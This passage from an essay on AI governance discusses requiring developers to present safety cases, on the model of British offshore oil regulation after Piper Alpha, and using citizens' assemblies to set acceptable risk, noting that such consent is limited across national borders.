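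Another option is to require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required them from offshore oil and gas operators since the 1990s, following a 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people. Requiring a safety case puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows its system best. A developer could argue that its model is safe because of test results, because people understand how it works, or because it has no access to anything dangerous. The developer could then make its case without fully explaining the model. But the company profits from approval, so it shouldn't also decide what counts as safe enough.

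Citizens could help set that limit through a citizens' assembly, which works much like a citizens' jury but usually has more members. In 2021, organisers used a lottery to choose 100 people from around the world for an assembly on climate change. A similar assembly on AI could hear what evaluators know about a model's risks and benefits, then recommend how much uncertainty to accept. Its organisers would have to let members reject the model, unlike the researchers in Brussels, who discouraged jurors from asking whether to use AI at all.

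An assembly cannot consent on behalf of everyone else, just as a patient cannot consent for her neighbours. A parliament could give the assembly's recommendations democratic authority by adopting them, but only within one country. A model released in California could disrupt a hospital in Kenya, where few people can vote in American elections. To protect people there, governments would have to agree on a common standard, and some would represent their citizens' views much better than others.
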